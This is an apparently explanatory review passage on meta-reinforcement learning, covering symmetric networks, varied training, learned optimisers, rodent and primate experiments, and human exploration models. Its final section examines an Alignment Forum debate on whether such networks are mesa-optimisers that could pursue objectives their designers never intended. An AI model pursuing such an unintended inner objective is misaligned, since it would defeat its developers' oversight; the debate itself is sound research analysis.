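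An ordinary network might also learn to handle shuffling if it trained on shuffled versions of the task. CartPole has four inputs and two actions, so only 48 orderings exist. Kirsch and colleagues compared the symmetric network only with an ordinary one trained on a single ordering. They showed that this training doesn't teach the ordinary network to handle shuffling, but they didn't test whether training on shuffled versions would.

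In another test, the agent moved around a grid containing a heart worth 1 and a trap worth −1. The ordinary network learned to go straight for the heart in every episode. The symmetric network's reward started near zero in each lifetime and gradually rose. With the two rewards swapped, the ordinary network kept collecting hearts and lost reward, while the symmetric network learned to collect traps.

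On this task, the symmetric network earned reward at a lower rate than the ordinary one on the training distribution. Hearts were good in every training episode, so the ordinary network could store this in its weights, while the symmetric one had to relearn it in each episode. The symmetric network also had to learn much more than the value of two objects, including which inputs describe neighbouring squares, because the program passes the grid to the network as a plain list of numbers. Kirsch and colleagues expect it to catch up with the ordinary network's rate of reward over a long enough lifetime, if it has learned a general-purpose algorithm, but their lifetimes of 500 steps were too short to show this.

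They present the swap as a test on an unseen task, but also point out that it is equivalent to exchanging the heart and trap inputs. The swap is therefore another relabelling for the symmetric network, with the same guaranteed result as the shuffle.

The architecture also needs more computation. If SymLA has as many small LSTMs as an ordinary network has weights, it is slower by a factor of $N^2$, where $N$ is the size of each LSTM's state. In the control tasks $N$ was 16, so the factor was 256. Kirsch and colleagues note that fewer LSTMs may be enough in practice because each one stores more than a single weight does.

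### From a grid to a balancing pole

The last experiment in the series is the hardest test of generality, because the test task isn't a relabelled version of the training task. Kirsch and colleagues trained networks only on a grid world, where the agent earned reward for each step that brought it closer to a target. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a cart. The symmetric network improved over its lifetime in CartPole, but the ordinary network didn't.

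Two features of the training helped. The agent received a reward on nearly every step, which made it easier to connect actions with their results. The program also mixed the observations with a new random linear transformation in each training lifetime, giving 16 numbers whose meaning the agent had to work out from scratch. Kirsch and colleagues say the mixing was necessary because grid observations consist of zeros and ones, while CartPole's vary continuously. Symmetry alone was therefore not enough, and mixing alone probably wasn't either, since the ordinary network probably trained with the same mixing.

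The result shows that the learned algorithm can do something useful in an environment with entirely different dynamics, which no experiment in this line of research has shown for an ordinary recurrent network. It is less clear how useful the algorithm is, because Kirsch and colleagues report its reward relative to a random policy. That establishes improvement but doesn't compare the algorithm with a standard reinforcement learning method given the same 500 steps. They also tested only one pair of environments. The networks in this experiment never trained on bandits, so we can't infer from it how a network that did would perform on other tasks.

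### Variety in training instead of symmetry

*Automating AI Research*, Kirsch's doctoral thesis (2025), arranges meta-learning methods by how much structure their designers build in. Methods at one end have a lot, for instance because they keep backpropagation and learn only the objective it optimises. Ordinary recurrent networks are near the other end, where generality has to come from the training data, and SymLA is in between. The thesis also describes transformers that moved from memorising, to identifying which training task they faced, to learning tasks in general. A large memory was an important condition for this, according to the thesis, so built-in symmetry may be only one way to get a general algorithm.

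In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a navigation task called ColorGrid to test whether varied training can do the same for relabelling. The agent moves on a grid where every square gives a different hidden reward. The labels of the squares are also scrambled, so a step to the next square can look to the agent like a jump across the grid. With 81 squares, the number of possible scramblings has 121 digits, so training can cover only a tiny share of them.

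Grigsby and colleagues trained an agent based on *RL²* with different numbers of scramblings and reward layouts, then gave it six episodes on each held-out problem. More of either improved its performance on these problems. But many of one didn't make up for too few of the other, and the gap between training and held-out performance closed only when the agent trained on many of both. An agent without built-in symmetry can therefore learn to cope with new labels, as long as its training problems vary in every way that the test problems will.

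### Goals that no training problem rewarded

The same limit applies to the agent's objective. In another task from Grigsby and colleagues, the agent must find a hidden goal on a circle while a hidden wind pushes it off course. The training problems included every wind direction but no goals in the upper-left quarter of the circle. The agent trained by ordinary meta-RL did well with new goals in the other three quarters but poorly with goals in the upper-left quarter.

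The agent failed even though the reward gave it enough information to find the goal. The reward rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, wherever the goal is, so an algorithm that moved in the direction of increasing reward would find it. The agent had instead learned to search the places where goals had been during training. A Bayes-optimal player for the training distribution would do the same, since its prior gives the missing quarter a probability of zero.

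Grigsby and colleagues report a more extreme case with a simulated walking robot. They trained agents on 10,000 versions of its body, with different proportions, joints and friction, but always rewarded walking forward. The agents adapted well to new bodies but not to new rewards for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. In the backward task, an agent that walks forward at full speed earns nothing and one that stands still earns about half the maximum, so even a crude response to the reward would have helped. Training did not require such a response because, although the body was a hidden parameter, the objective was the same in every episode and the weights could store it.

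Grigsby and colleagues propose a hybrid, MetaBFM, which also practises without rewards. It learns a set of features $\phi(s)$ that describe each state, and a policy for every objective of the form

$$r(s) = \phi(s)^\top z.$$

When the agent meets a new objective, it uses linear regression to estimate $z$ from the rewards received so far, then switches to the matching policy. This way, it adapted to the missing quarter of the circle and to the robot's three new tasks. In the task with the wind, it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on runs of only three. Part of this generality comes from the regression, a hand-designed algorithm that works the same way for any rewards.

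On ordinary walking, this mode was noticeably worse than the agent trained on that reward. MetaBFM nearly matched that agent when switched to a mode that follows the rewards as an ordinary meta-RL agent would, but someone has to choose the mode. On Meta-World's tabletop tasks for a robot arm, MetaBFM trained on 45 tasks and failed on the five held-out ones in both modes. It could still learn to reach for a hidden point in all 50 environments, a behaviour it had practised while exploring.

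### Recurrent agents and their rivals on control tasks

Recurrent agents that transfer poorly don't always make up for it with excellent performance on their training tasks. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* accepts the evidence that *RL²* comes close to Bayes-optimal play on simple bandits. But it describes *RL²* as improving slightly at the start and then hardly at all on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, even when the problems come from the training distribution.

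On tasks outside the training distribution, whether a recurrent network does better than another method depends on the method. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) trains a set of starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary gradient descent should solve a new task. In a task where a simulated runner has to match a hidden target speed, a recurrent network with frozen weights handled unfamiliar problems better than MAML did. One might have expected MAML to do better, since its weights keep changing on each new problem.

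| | Problems from the training distribution | Problems outside it |
|---|---|---|
| *RL²* | about −25 | about −150 |
| MAML | about −150 | −400 or worse |

These rewards are the review's approximate readings of published curves, and values nearer zero are better. Both methods lost a lot of reward outside the distribution, and *RL²* stayed ahead partly because it had started ahead. The review suggests that *RL²*'s fast adaptation explains the result, but says that the cause can't be determined from the published curves. This test is also much closer to training than the move from a grid to CartPole, because only the problem changes and the body, inputs and actions stay the same.

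Researchers have also used meta-learning to learn parts of the training procedure, rather than an agent that adapts with frozen weights. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to learn loss functions, which define what an agent's training should improve, and optimisers, which determine how its weights change. One method trained a neural network to serve as the loss function or optimiser. Others trained a second network or a formula to imitate the first, or asked a language model to propose improvements to a hand-written algorithm as code. Goldie and colleagues then measured the rewards of agents trained with each result, both on the tasks used to develop it and on others, including simulated robots, simplified Atari games and CartPole.

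For one loss function, the language model's versions performed worst on the original tasks and best on new ones. They closely resembled PPO, the widely used hand-written algorithm from which the search had started. The results for a recurrent optimiser were similar. Goldie and colleagues call the trained network "performant but overfit", and the language model's proposal, which was close to the standard optimiser Adam, did better on new tasks. However, the proposal's learning rate was tuned separately for each environment, including the test environments, so part of its advantage came from extra information about them.

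The simpler methods didn't always do best. When an optimiser had to use a dozen different inputs, the language model and the formulas failed badly, and only trained networks worked. Training a second network of the same size to imitate the first sometimes improved performance on new tasks without requiring extra experience. Each comparison rests on a single run of the compute-intensive outer training, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. The learned components also produce agents by changing the agents' weights over a long training run, so they are poor evidence about what an LSTM does in 100 pulls of a bandit.

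## The same tasks in mice, monkeys and people

Experimenters can freeze an artificial network's weights and check whether it still learns, but they can't do the same to an animal because its synapses (the connections between neurons, which correspond to the weights) keep changing throughout an experiment. If an animal learns each new problem faster than the last, the fast learning may happen in its brain activity, as it does in the activations of Wang's networks, or the animal may have become more efficient at changing its synapses.

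### The prefrontal proposal

In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain learns slowly by changing its synapses and quickly through changes in neural activity. In their account, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, forms a recurrent network with the deeper areas it connects to. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, signals the prediction error (the reward received minus the reward expected), and this signal gradually trains the network's connections over many related tasks. The trained network then learns quickly within each task through its activity.

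The proposal would explain two puzzling findings from monkeys. The first is that prefrontal neurons respond to the last choice, its reward and the current value of the options, as if they ran a reinforcement learning algorithm of their own. Wang and colleagues trained a network on the same kind of choice task and found units that responded to the same things. This similarity is weak evidence for the proposal, because the network receives its last action and reward as inputs, and Mikulik's untrained networks also stored the history of choices and rewards.

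The second finding concerns dopamine responses in a task where only one of two targets gave juice and the targets sometimes swapped roles. Once a monkey had experienced the change at one target, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had experienced that target's new value. Simple learning from prediction errors would need that experience, but a recurrent network trained on such swaps could infer the new value because the two targets work like linked arms of a bandit. The network's value estimate feeds into the prediction error, so the dopamine signal would also reflect the link.

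These recordings don't establish where the fast learning happens. If the proposal is right, blocking synaptic change in the prefrontal cortex should impair an inexperienced animal's progress across sessions but leave an expert's trial-by-trial learning intact.

### Mice at two water spouts

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this prediction in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region whose neurons respond to the value of options. Thirsty mice licked a left or right spout for a drop of water. On each trial, a program loaded one spout with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1, or with the closer probabilities 0.525 and 0.175. The probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal.

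A loaded drop stayed in place until the mouse took it, so a spout became more likely to hold a drop the longer the mouse left it alone, as in the matching task that Wang and colleagues simulated. The poorer spout became the better choice after eight trials of neglect with the first pair of probabilities, and after three with the closer pair.

Hattori and colleagues trained five recurrent networks on the same task. They used simple units without an LSTM's gates, because biological neurons don't have them. They chose to update the weights only between sessions of 500 trials, because networks that update their weights after every trial can track the better spout through those updates instead of through their activations. The model therefore illustrates the proposal but isn't evidence that brains work this way.

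Over many sessions, both mice and networks learned to favour the side that had recently given more rewards. The networks also learned to switch sides regardless of reward, which let them collect drops waiting on the other side. The mice did not learn this, even after about two weeks on a preliminary task that rewarded only alternation.

### Blocking synaptic change and blocking activity

Hattori and colleagues blocked synaptic change with a protein that, under blue light, inhibits an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses but leaves existing connections intact. They switched the light on for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive training sessions, and compared five treated mice with five littermates that lacked the inhibitor.

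The two groups performed alike for the first five days. After that, the treated mice chose the better side less often than the controls and relied less on past rewards. The groups did not differ in how they used past choices, so the treatment did not simply preserve the alternation habit from the preliminary task.

The treated mice still learned, but more slowly. *IP$^{2}$-RSNN* (2025), which presents a brain-inspired model of learning to learn, describes the block as abolishing the effect, while Hattori and colleagues report a delay. The learning that remained could come from synapses that the light didn't reach, other kinds of synaptic change or other brain areas.

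Hattori and colleagues first trained another five mice to expert level without the block, then switched the light on in every second session. They found no detectable change in how these mice used past rewards. Of the experiments in this line, this one comes closest to freezing an animal's weights, and its result matches the proposal's prediction.

The experiment is still a much weaker test than freezing a network. With only five mice, it could miss a small effect, and the inhibitor doesn't block some forms of synaptic change, as Hattori and colleagues acknowledge. The inhibitor also acts in only one region. According to the standard theory of dopamine, reward learning happens in the synapses of the striatum, a deeper area. An expert mouse could still be using those synapses to learn from trial to trial.

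In six other mice, Hattori and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on about 13% of trials, from shortly after the pause between trials began until the mouse could choose. On those trials, the mice largely stopped basing their choices on past rewards and fell back on a preference for one side, which drifted slowly over days. Their choices did not become more random. Silencing 30% of a trained network's units just before a choice had similar effects.

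On the following trials, however, the mice largely recovered their use of past rewards. Wiping an LSTM's activations between two trials would force it to relearn the bandit from the beginning. The mice kept a usable record through more than six seconds of silencing, so that record probably wasn't held only in this region's activity. The region may instead be needed to turn a record held elsewhere into a choice. Hattori and colleagues likewise expect other areas to help maintain and update the values.

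Recordings from seven mice provide further evidence of slow changes in the region. Over training, its activity carried more information about the value of the last chosen side and the total value of both sides, and the patterns that carried this information became more stable. But information about the difference in value between the sides, which should drive the choice, did not increase, although it did in the networks. Hattori and colleagues also report that blocking plasticity for 30 sessions did not alter the region's value signals. They present this as evidence that the neurons stayed healthy, but the result also makes it harder to attribute the slower learning to weaker value signals.

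The task also limits what the experiment can show about generality. The better spout could be on either side, with one of two pairs of reward probabilities, so the mice faced the same four situations repeatedly. They became better at learning which one they were in, but Hattori and colleagues did not test whether this skill would carry over to other probabilities or another kind of choice.

### Faster learning through changing weights

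In Goudar, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2023), *Schema formation in a neural population subspace underlies learning-to-learn*, a recurrent network learns successive problems faster, even though it learns only through changes to its weights. Each problem has two new pictures, and the network must learn which of two responses goes with each. On every trial, it receives ten numbers describing one picture, waits for one second after the picture disappears and then responds. An algorithm adjusts the weights after every trial to reduce the error in the response. Once the network performs well enough, the next problem begins.

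The first problem took a few thousand trials and the second a few hundred. Over the next few hundred problems, the number fell to about 20, close to what well-trained monkeys need. Thirty networks with different starting weights averaged about 21 trials at the end. The training algorithm only reduced the error on the current problem and did not reward fast learning, whereas the outer algorithm in meta-RL rewards a network for improving early in an episode.

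The network learns faster because it reuses old activity patterns. While learning its first problem, it develops patterns for holding still during the delay and then giving one response or the other. On the next problem, it can use the same patterns and only has to connect new pictures to them. Across the first 50 problems, patterns related to the decision varied along only two or three directions but accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's activity.

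Goudar and colleagues tested whether this reuse causes the faster learning. After the first problem, they altered the network's output weights so that the old decision patterns no longer controlled its responses, and then froze those weights. The network had to build new decision patterns and learned the second problem as slowly as an untrained network learns its first. Learning did not slow in this way when they froze the output weights without altering them, or when they instead altered how the patterns related to the pictures affected the network's output.

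This explains the large drop after the first problem, but not why learning keeps getting faster over hundreds more. For that, Goudar and colleagues compared the activity during a trial before and after the network learned a problem. Let $r'_t$ be the activity at time $t$ before learning, $r_t$ the activity after learning, and $z_t = r_t - r'_t$ the gap between them. If $F$ is the step that the activity takes under the old weights and $\Delta F$ is the extra step that the weight changes add, then

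$$z_{t+1} - z_t = \big[F(r_t) - F(r'_t)\big] + \Delta F(r_t).$$

The term in brackets comes from the old weights and accounts for most of the activity's shift to its new path, because a small push early in the trial is enough for the old weights to carry the activity the rest of the way. But a new picture also disturbs the decision patterns in unhelpful directions, and the weight changes mainly cancel this disturbance. These corrections accumulate over many problems and make the decision patterns less sensitive to new pictures. Later problems then need smaller weight changes, which take fewer trials.

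This network could not learn a new problem with its weights frozen. Its only inputs are the picture and a signal to hold still, so its activations carry no information about whether its last response was right. Yet it learns faster over hundreds of problems, as Harlow's monkeys did. Faster learning across problems therefore doesn't prove that a learner has a learning algorithm running in its activity. Blocking synaptic change in a learner that is already an expert would test whether it learns new problems through its activity or through changes to its synapses.

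| Test | Network that learns in its activations | Goudar's network | Hattori's mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More practice | Learns faster | Learns faster | Learn faster |
| Block weight changes in a beginner | No progress across problems | No progress | Slower progress |
| Block weight changes in an expert | Still learns within a problem | Stops learning | No detectable change |
| Silence activity in an expert | Chooses poorly | Chooses poorly | Largely stop using past rewards |

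The last row can't be used to tell the two networks apart, because both need their activity to make a choice. In the third row, the mice resemble the network that learns in its activations, though the doubts about other brain regions and other forms of synaptic change still apply.

The speed of learning may be another clue, though not a decisive one. Wang's successful networks on the picture task, like Harlow's experienced monkeys, usually needed only one trial to identify the right object, while Goudar's network still needed about 20 trials per problem. Small weight changes after each trial may be too slow for one-trial learning. But Goudar's problems also require the network to learn two associations, and a brain's synapses could change much more in a single trial than the network's weights do.

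### Recordings from rats and monkeys

*Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same reuse in three macaques. In each session, the monkeys learned which button to press for new pairs of pictures while the researchers recorded from the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. A decoder trained on the first pair to predict a monkey's button choice from neural activity also worked on later pairs, so the monkeys reused activity related to the decision. Activity related to the pictures was much less stable, and a decoder for the pictures failed even when the first pair returned.

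Tian and colleagues also report that more reuse was associated with faster learning. Learning did not speed up steadily, however. Two of the three monkeys learned the second pair significantly faster than the first, but the one monkey that went on to a third pair took longer to learn it than the second. When the researchers reversed the buttons for the first pair, the two monkeys tested learned more slowly than they had the first time. Harlow's monkeys eventually handled reversals easily, after practising them on more than a hundred problems. As in the networks, what an animal learns quickly seems to depend on which changes it has practised.

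These recordings support Goudar's account of reuse, but they don't rule out learning through changes in activity. A network that learned this way could also reuse the same decision patterns for each new pair.

Rats also reuse patterns of neural activity across problems, although this can take time to develop. NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021) summarises a study in which rats' orbitofrontal activity converged on a shared pattern as they learned a series of odour problems. In *Hippocampal output suppresses orbitofrontal cortex schema cell formation*, activity shared between two mazes became less common on the first day of new problems and then recovered with training, so at least in that experiment, the rats did not carry the shared patterns over intact.

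Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, come closer to the 2018 proposal because they examined how prefrontal activity changes after each outcome. Four rats moved between three patches, each with two ports that gave rewards with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. After one to two weeks of practice, the researchers added a rule: a port became less likely to give a reward each time the rat visited it, and its reward probability recovered only when the rat went to another patch. The best patch changed from session to session, but the rule stayed the same.

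At first, the rats stayed in a patch until the rewards ran out. After more practice, they left the best patch to visit a poorer one briefly and then returned, often even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. Sun and colleagues fitted a model with a depletion factor, where 1 means that a rat ignores the depletion rule. The fitted factor fell from near 1 towards the true value of 0.8.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex changed in a corresponding way. Early on, a reward and a missing reward pushed the activity in opposite directions. Later, both outcomes moved it towards the state that preceded leaving the patch, as they should if the rat expects the patch to run down anyway. The activity also reset on the way to a new patch, before the rat knew whether it would find a reward there. Single neurons encoded value about as strongly as before, so the change was in how the neurons'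 joint activity developed over time.

The proposal predicts this if slow learning reshapes a fast algorithm in the prefrontal cortex. But Sun and colleagues observed the change in activity and didn't block synaptic plasticity, so the experiment doesn't establish that activity in this region does the fast learning. The changes could also reflect values computed elsewhere in the rat's brain.

### People and algorithms of limited length

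The evidence for people comes from their choices, which earlier comparisons show explore bandits differently from trained networks and ideal players. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) suggest that people use the best algorithm that fits in limited storage. They tested this by training recurrent networks as in *RL²*, but with a cap on the learned algorithm's description length, meaning the number of bits needed to store the network's weights.

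They did not give each weight a fixed value. They trained a probability distribution $q$ over the weights, and a new set of weights came from it for each episode. The training problem was to maximise the average total reward subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big] \le C,$$

where $p$ is a fixed prior distribution over the weights and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Mikulik used to compare predictions. A weight that can stay close to the prior costs almost nothing, while one that needs a precise value costs a lot. A small $C$ therefore forces the network to play with mostly imprecise weights.

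The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 44 people each played 20 two-armed bandits for ten trials. Binz and Schulz trained networks on the same distribution of bandits with limits from 1 to 10,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). To describe how each network explored, they fitted its choices with

$$P(\text{choose arm 1}) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2 U + w_3 \frac{V}{S}\right).$$

Here $V$ is the difference between the arms' estimated means, $U$ is the difference in uncertainty about them, $S$ is the total uncertainty, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. If only $w_1$ is nonzero, the player favours the better-looking arm with a fixed amount of randomness. The weight $w_2$ measures a UCB-style bonus for the more uncertain arm. If $w_3 = 1$ and the other weights are zero, the player uses Thompson sampling, which is more random when the player knows less. If one arm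 looks better by 1 point, Thompson sampling chooses it 84% of the time when $S = 1$ but only 60% of the time when $S = 4$.

| Limit | Approximate storage | How the networks explored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 nats | up to 18 bytes | Very noisy choices that slightly favoured the better-looking arm |
| 100 to 1,000 nats | 18 to 180 bytes | Increasingly like Thompson sampling, with some fixed randomness |
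| 1,000 to 10,000 nats | 180 to 1,800 bytes | Mostly like Thompson sampling, with a small bonus for uncertainty |

Regret fell as the limit rose. Binz and Schulz then fitted the limit and a rate of random errors to each person's choices. They compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how badly a model predicts the choices and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower is better. The limited networks scored 5562.63. The best alternative was the formula above with all three weights fitted to each person, which scored 6158.91. Ordinary *RL²* networks, which have no limit, also fitted worse. The limited networks best described the choices of 32 of the 44 people.

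The 596-point gap overstates how much better the limited networks predict people's choices. If the totals are sums of the individual scores, about 233 points come from the penalty for the rival model's extra parameter. The remaining points mean that the limited networks assigned people's actual choices a typical probability of about 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the rival model, which is a small but consistent advantage over 8,800 choices.

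Binz and Schulz also compared the limit with brain damage and with age. In the Iowa Gambling Task, two arms always pay 100 but have penalties that average 125, and two safer arms pay 50 with penalties that average 25. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex keep choosing the first two and lose money. Networks with a low enough limit did the same, probably because the constant gain is easier to learn than the irregular penalty. Silencing units in a fully trained network would have been a closer comparison, because a brain injury removes tissue after learning, while the limit restricts the algorithm during training.

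In another bandit task, 147 people aged 12 to 28 had either one or six free choices left. Older participants were more likely to use the six choices to try the arm they knew less about, and so were networks with a higher storage limit. The effect in the networks was about half as large as in people. Training the networks on noisier rewards narrowed this gap but didn't close it, so storage alone doesn't explain the change with age.

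These comparisons concern how people choose, and they would fit equally well if the fast learning took place in synapses. Binz and Schulz suggest that short algorithms could also work across more kinds of problem, because a tight limit on their length leaves little room for details of the training problems. But they trained separate networks for each of the three tasks and did not test whether a network trained on one could perform another.

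## The dispute over "spontaneous" learning algorithms

In 2020, Matt Botvinick, an author of the 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex and then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, described the work on a podcast. Adam Scholl summarised the interview and the paper in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to Scholl's summary, a second learning algorithm appears without anyone designing it whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the training problems are related.

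Scholl wrote that this alarmed him, because he saw it as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimisation. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for the options that score best on some objective. Training selects the model for its results and doesn't set that inner objective directly, so the model could optimise for something its designers didn't intend. Commenters argued about whether the experiments should surprise anyone, and whether a network that learns within an episode is searching for anything.

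### Botvinick's own words

The transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Matt Botvinick* supports most of Scholl's summary. Botvinick says that a second learning algorithm emerges "out of thin air", and that the effect seemed "almost magical" when his group first noticed it. If a system meets the three conditions, he says, "You can't stop it." He contrasts this with other meta-learning methods, in which somebody has to engineer a particular learning algorithm.

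Scholl reads him as saying that his group didn't intend to build a system that learns to learn, but he doesn't say that, and the group's first paper suggests that they did. In 2016 Wang and colleagues presented their method as an extension of work by Hochreiter and colleagues from 2001, who had trained recurrent networks on families of supervised problems and found that they kept improving with their weights held constant. Wang and colleagues also cited work on this effect from as early as 1990, and wrote that they "anticipated" one-trial learning on Harlow's task. But published introductions don't always follow the order of events, and the group may have noticed the effect first and found the precedents later.

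Botvinick also calls an earlier network, whose memory had separate slots, the "same exact story" and says that reinforcement learning shaped what it stored and read out. But Wang and colleagues list that network among the supervised systems. It therefore supports the idea that memory and related problems can produce learning in a network's activations, but it isn't a second example of reinforcement learning doing so.

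The claim "You can't stop it" is too strong. The bandit networks that received no reward input chose at chance, and most of Norman and Clune's networks settled on a safe arm and never explored, although all of them met Scholl's three conditions.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, replied that the result follows from basic theory. As in any partially observable problem, the best policy for a bandit depends on the history of choices and rewards, so successful training produces a policy that uses that history. Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and moves its paddle based on the ball's position.

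Shah objected mainly to how strongly readers had reacted. For example, someone might give a 30% chance to the claim that reinforcement learning tends to produce mesa-optimisers. If they assign a probability of 0.95 to bandit networks improving within an episode whether or not the claim is true, seeing that improvement leaves their estimate at 30%. If they assign 0.95 when the claim is true and only 0.6 when it is false, their estimate rises to about 40%. Shah thought the first case applied to anyone who knew the theory.

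Several readers changed their minds. One who had called the result "a big deal" became less sure, and a moderator who had featured the post added that they no longer particularly endorsed it.

Part of the disagreement was about words. In an earlier thread, Shah had written that he was fairly confident learning was not moving from the weights to the activations. When Scholl asked him to clarify, he accepted that description on his own understanding of "learning". He also agreed that one can reasonably say both that the network conditions on its observations and that training gives rise to a separate learning algorithm.

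Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, explained why training should produce a second learning algorithm inside the network when the outer algorithm already learns. The outer algorithm can respond to an action only after the network has taken it and received the reward. If acting well within an episode requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself. One commenter objected that the outer algorithm could update the weights after every step. It could, but in these experiments one set of weights has to work for thousands of bandits with different answers.

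Shah's argument is right about the best policy, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Even a reader who already expected a successful network to learn within an episode would have needed the experiments to know that a small LSTM would beat Thompson sampling on two arms, or that about three quarters of the single-LSTM runs on Harlow's task would fall short of the maximum.

### Were the researchers surprised?

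Scholl answered that the researchers seemed surprised. Most were neuroscientists by training, but nearly all had worked on earlier machine learning papers, so he doubted they didn't know the theory. Shah said this puzzled him too and conceded that it was evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to reinforcement learning researchers.

Scholl cited *RL²*, the OpenAI paper by Duan and colleagues, as further support from a second group, but much of what he attributed to it came from the first group's 2016 paper, by Wang and colleagues. His first quotation, that the trained agent "also acts as the learning algorithm", is from *RL²*. The longer passage he credits to OpenAI, about a learned procedure entirely separate from the one that trains the weights, is from the paper by Wang and colleagues, as is the experiment on planning that he describes next.

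The real *RL²* paper fits Shah's view better. Duan and colleagues set out to replace a hand-designed fast learning algorithm with one that a network learns from data, and they report that they succeeded. Shah described the paper similarly. Even Wang and colleagues use the word "surprising" for the narrower result that a training method with no planning produced behaviour that looked like planning.

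### The two-step task

That result comes from the two-step task, in which action A leads to state X three quarters of the time and to state Y otherwise, while action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the state with the higher probability changes at random between episodes.

Suppose the player chooses A, lands in Y by chance and gets a reward. A player that repeats rewarded actions, which neuroscientists call model-free, will choose A again. A model-based player works out the consequences of its actions and will switch to B, because B usually leads to Y. The trained network showed a clear model-based pattern, and Scholl took this as a sign of search, since model-based players look ahead.

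A player can produce the same pattern without looking ahead. The routes were the same in every training episode, so the weights could store a rule that chooses A if X has just paid or Y has just failed to pay, and otherwise chooses B. Like a planner, a player following this rule switches after a lucky reward in Y. It picks the better action 90% of the time and earns 0.66 per trial, compared with 0.70 for always choosing the better action, 0.58 for repeating rewarded actions and switching after failures, and 0.50 for random choice. A player that counts the evidence over several trials does better still, and then faces the easy linked bandit with an extra step. Wang and colleagues themselves warned that the pattern has other interpretations, citing work by Akam and colleagues from 2015.

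The random decision problems in Duan and colleagues' paper are harder to solve with a stored rule. Each problem has ten states and five actions, the payouts and the routes between states are hidden, and the agent gets several attempts of ten steps each. The competing hand-designed methods estimate the payouts and routes, then plan from those estimates. Over ten attempts the network earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best of these methods. Over 100 attempts it fell behind, earning 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

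Performing as well as planning algorithms is better evidence that a network plans than the two-step pattern is, but it is still indirect. Duan and colleagues suggest that the network does better on short runs because it starts exploiting sooner. They count 140 unknown quantities in each problem, and ten attempts are too few to estimate them well, so the network's advantage appears where no method can plan accurately.

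Scholl also found it hard to imagine how the *RL²* agent could find targets in mazes quickly without something that could be described as search. The agent does search the maze, in that it moves around until it finds the target, and it can use what it found on later attempts. But mesa-optimisation requires the network to search internally, comparing possible actions or plans before it moves. A walker can get out of many mazes without comparing plans, by following the left-hand wall.

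### Following the winner

Nevan Wichers argued that the networks might use a very simple heuristic, such as choosing the picture with the best recent reward 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Gwern Branwen replied that such a rule is suboptimal and would need only one neuron to track the winner. He pointed to meta-RL researchers' usual argument that the networks learn to track the statistics an ideal Bayesian player would use.

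Which side is right depends on the task. In Harlow's task, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy earns the maximum reward and needs only one bit of memory beyond what it takes to recognise the pictures, so a network's behaviour on this task could not reveal a more sophisticated algorithm.

On two independent arms, the same one-bit rule does clearly worse than a trained network. When the payout probabilities are drawn uniformly, its average regret over 100 trials is about 7.7, compared with 4.2 for the two-armed symmetric network that Kirsch and colleagues trained. Random choice has a regret of 16.7, so the rule still removes more than half of that regret.

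Duan and colleagues had already tested a stronger version of Wichers's rule, the greedy rule, with and without occasional random pulls. The table gives average total rewards.

| Arms | Pulls | Greedy | Greedy with occasional random pulls | UCB | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
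| 50 | 500 | 402.8 | 413.6 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

With five arms and ten pulls, following the winner does almost as well as the network. Over 100 pulls, it does worse than the network, so Wichers's explanation doesn't fit the networks given 100 pulls.

UCB performs about as well as the network over 100 pulls and better over 500, although it never evaluates sequences of future pulls. So a network might explore well and earn high rewards without doing anything that resembles planning.

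Gwern's account doesn't require planning either. He describes the networks' method as amortised inference, meaning that training does the heavy computation in advance and the trained network produces the answer directly. In his account, a fairly simple decision rule can then turn the tracked statistics into a choice. Working out the Bayes-optimal policy for a bandit takes a search through possible futures, but a network that training has fitted to that policy can follow it without searching.

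### Behaviour and internal structure

Shah separated two claims that readers were conflating. He wrote in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* that the paper should count as "~zero evidence" about whether a network's weights will come to encode a search algorithm. The other claim was that a trained policy will learn without changes to its weights, and he couldn't imagine how an intelligent system could fail to do so. Hubinger agreed that the experiments were not evidence about the internal structure of models, and so not really evidence about mesa-optimisation.

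Scholl asked how this fitted with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that introduced the term and that Hubinger co-wrote. The paper had called these experiments "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". The two statements are compatible, because the experiments could be the closest example in a young field and still be far from demonstrating a mesa-optimizer.

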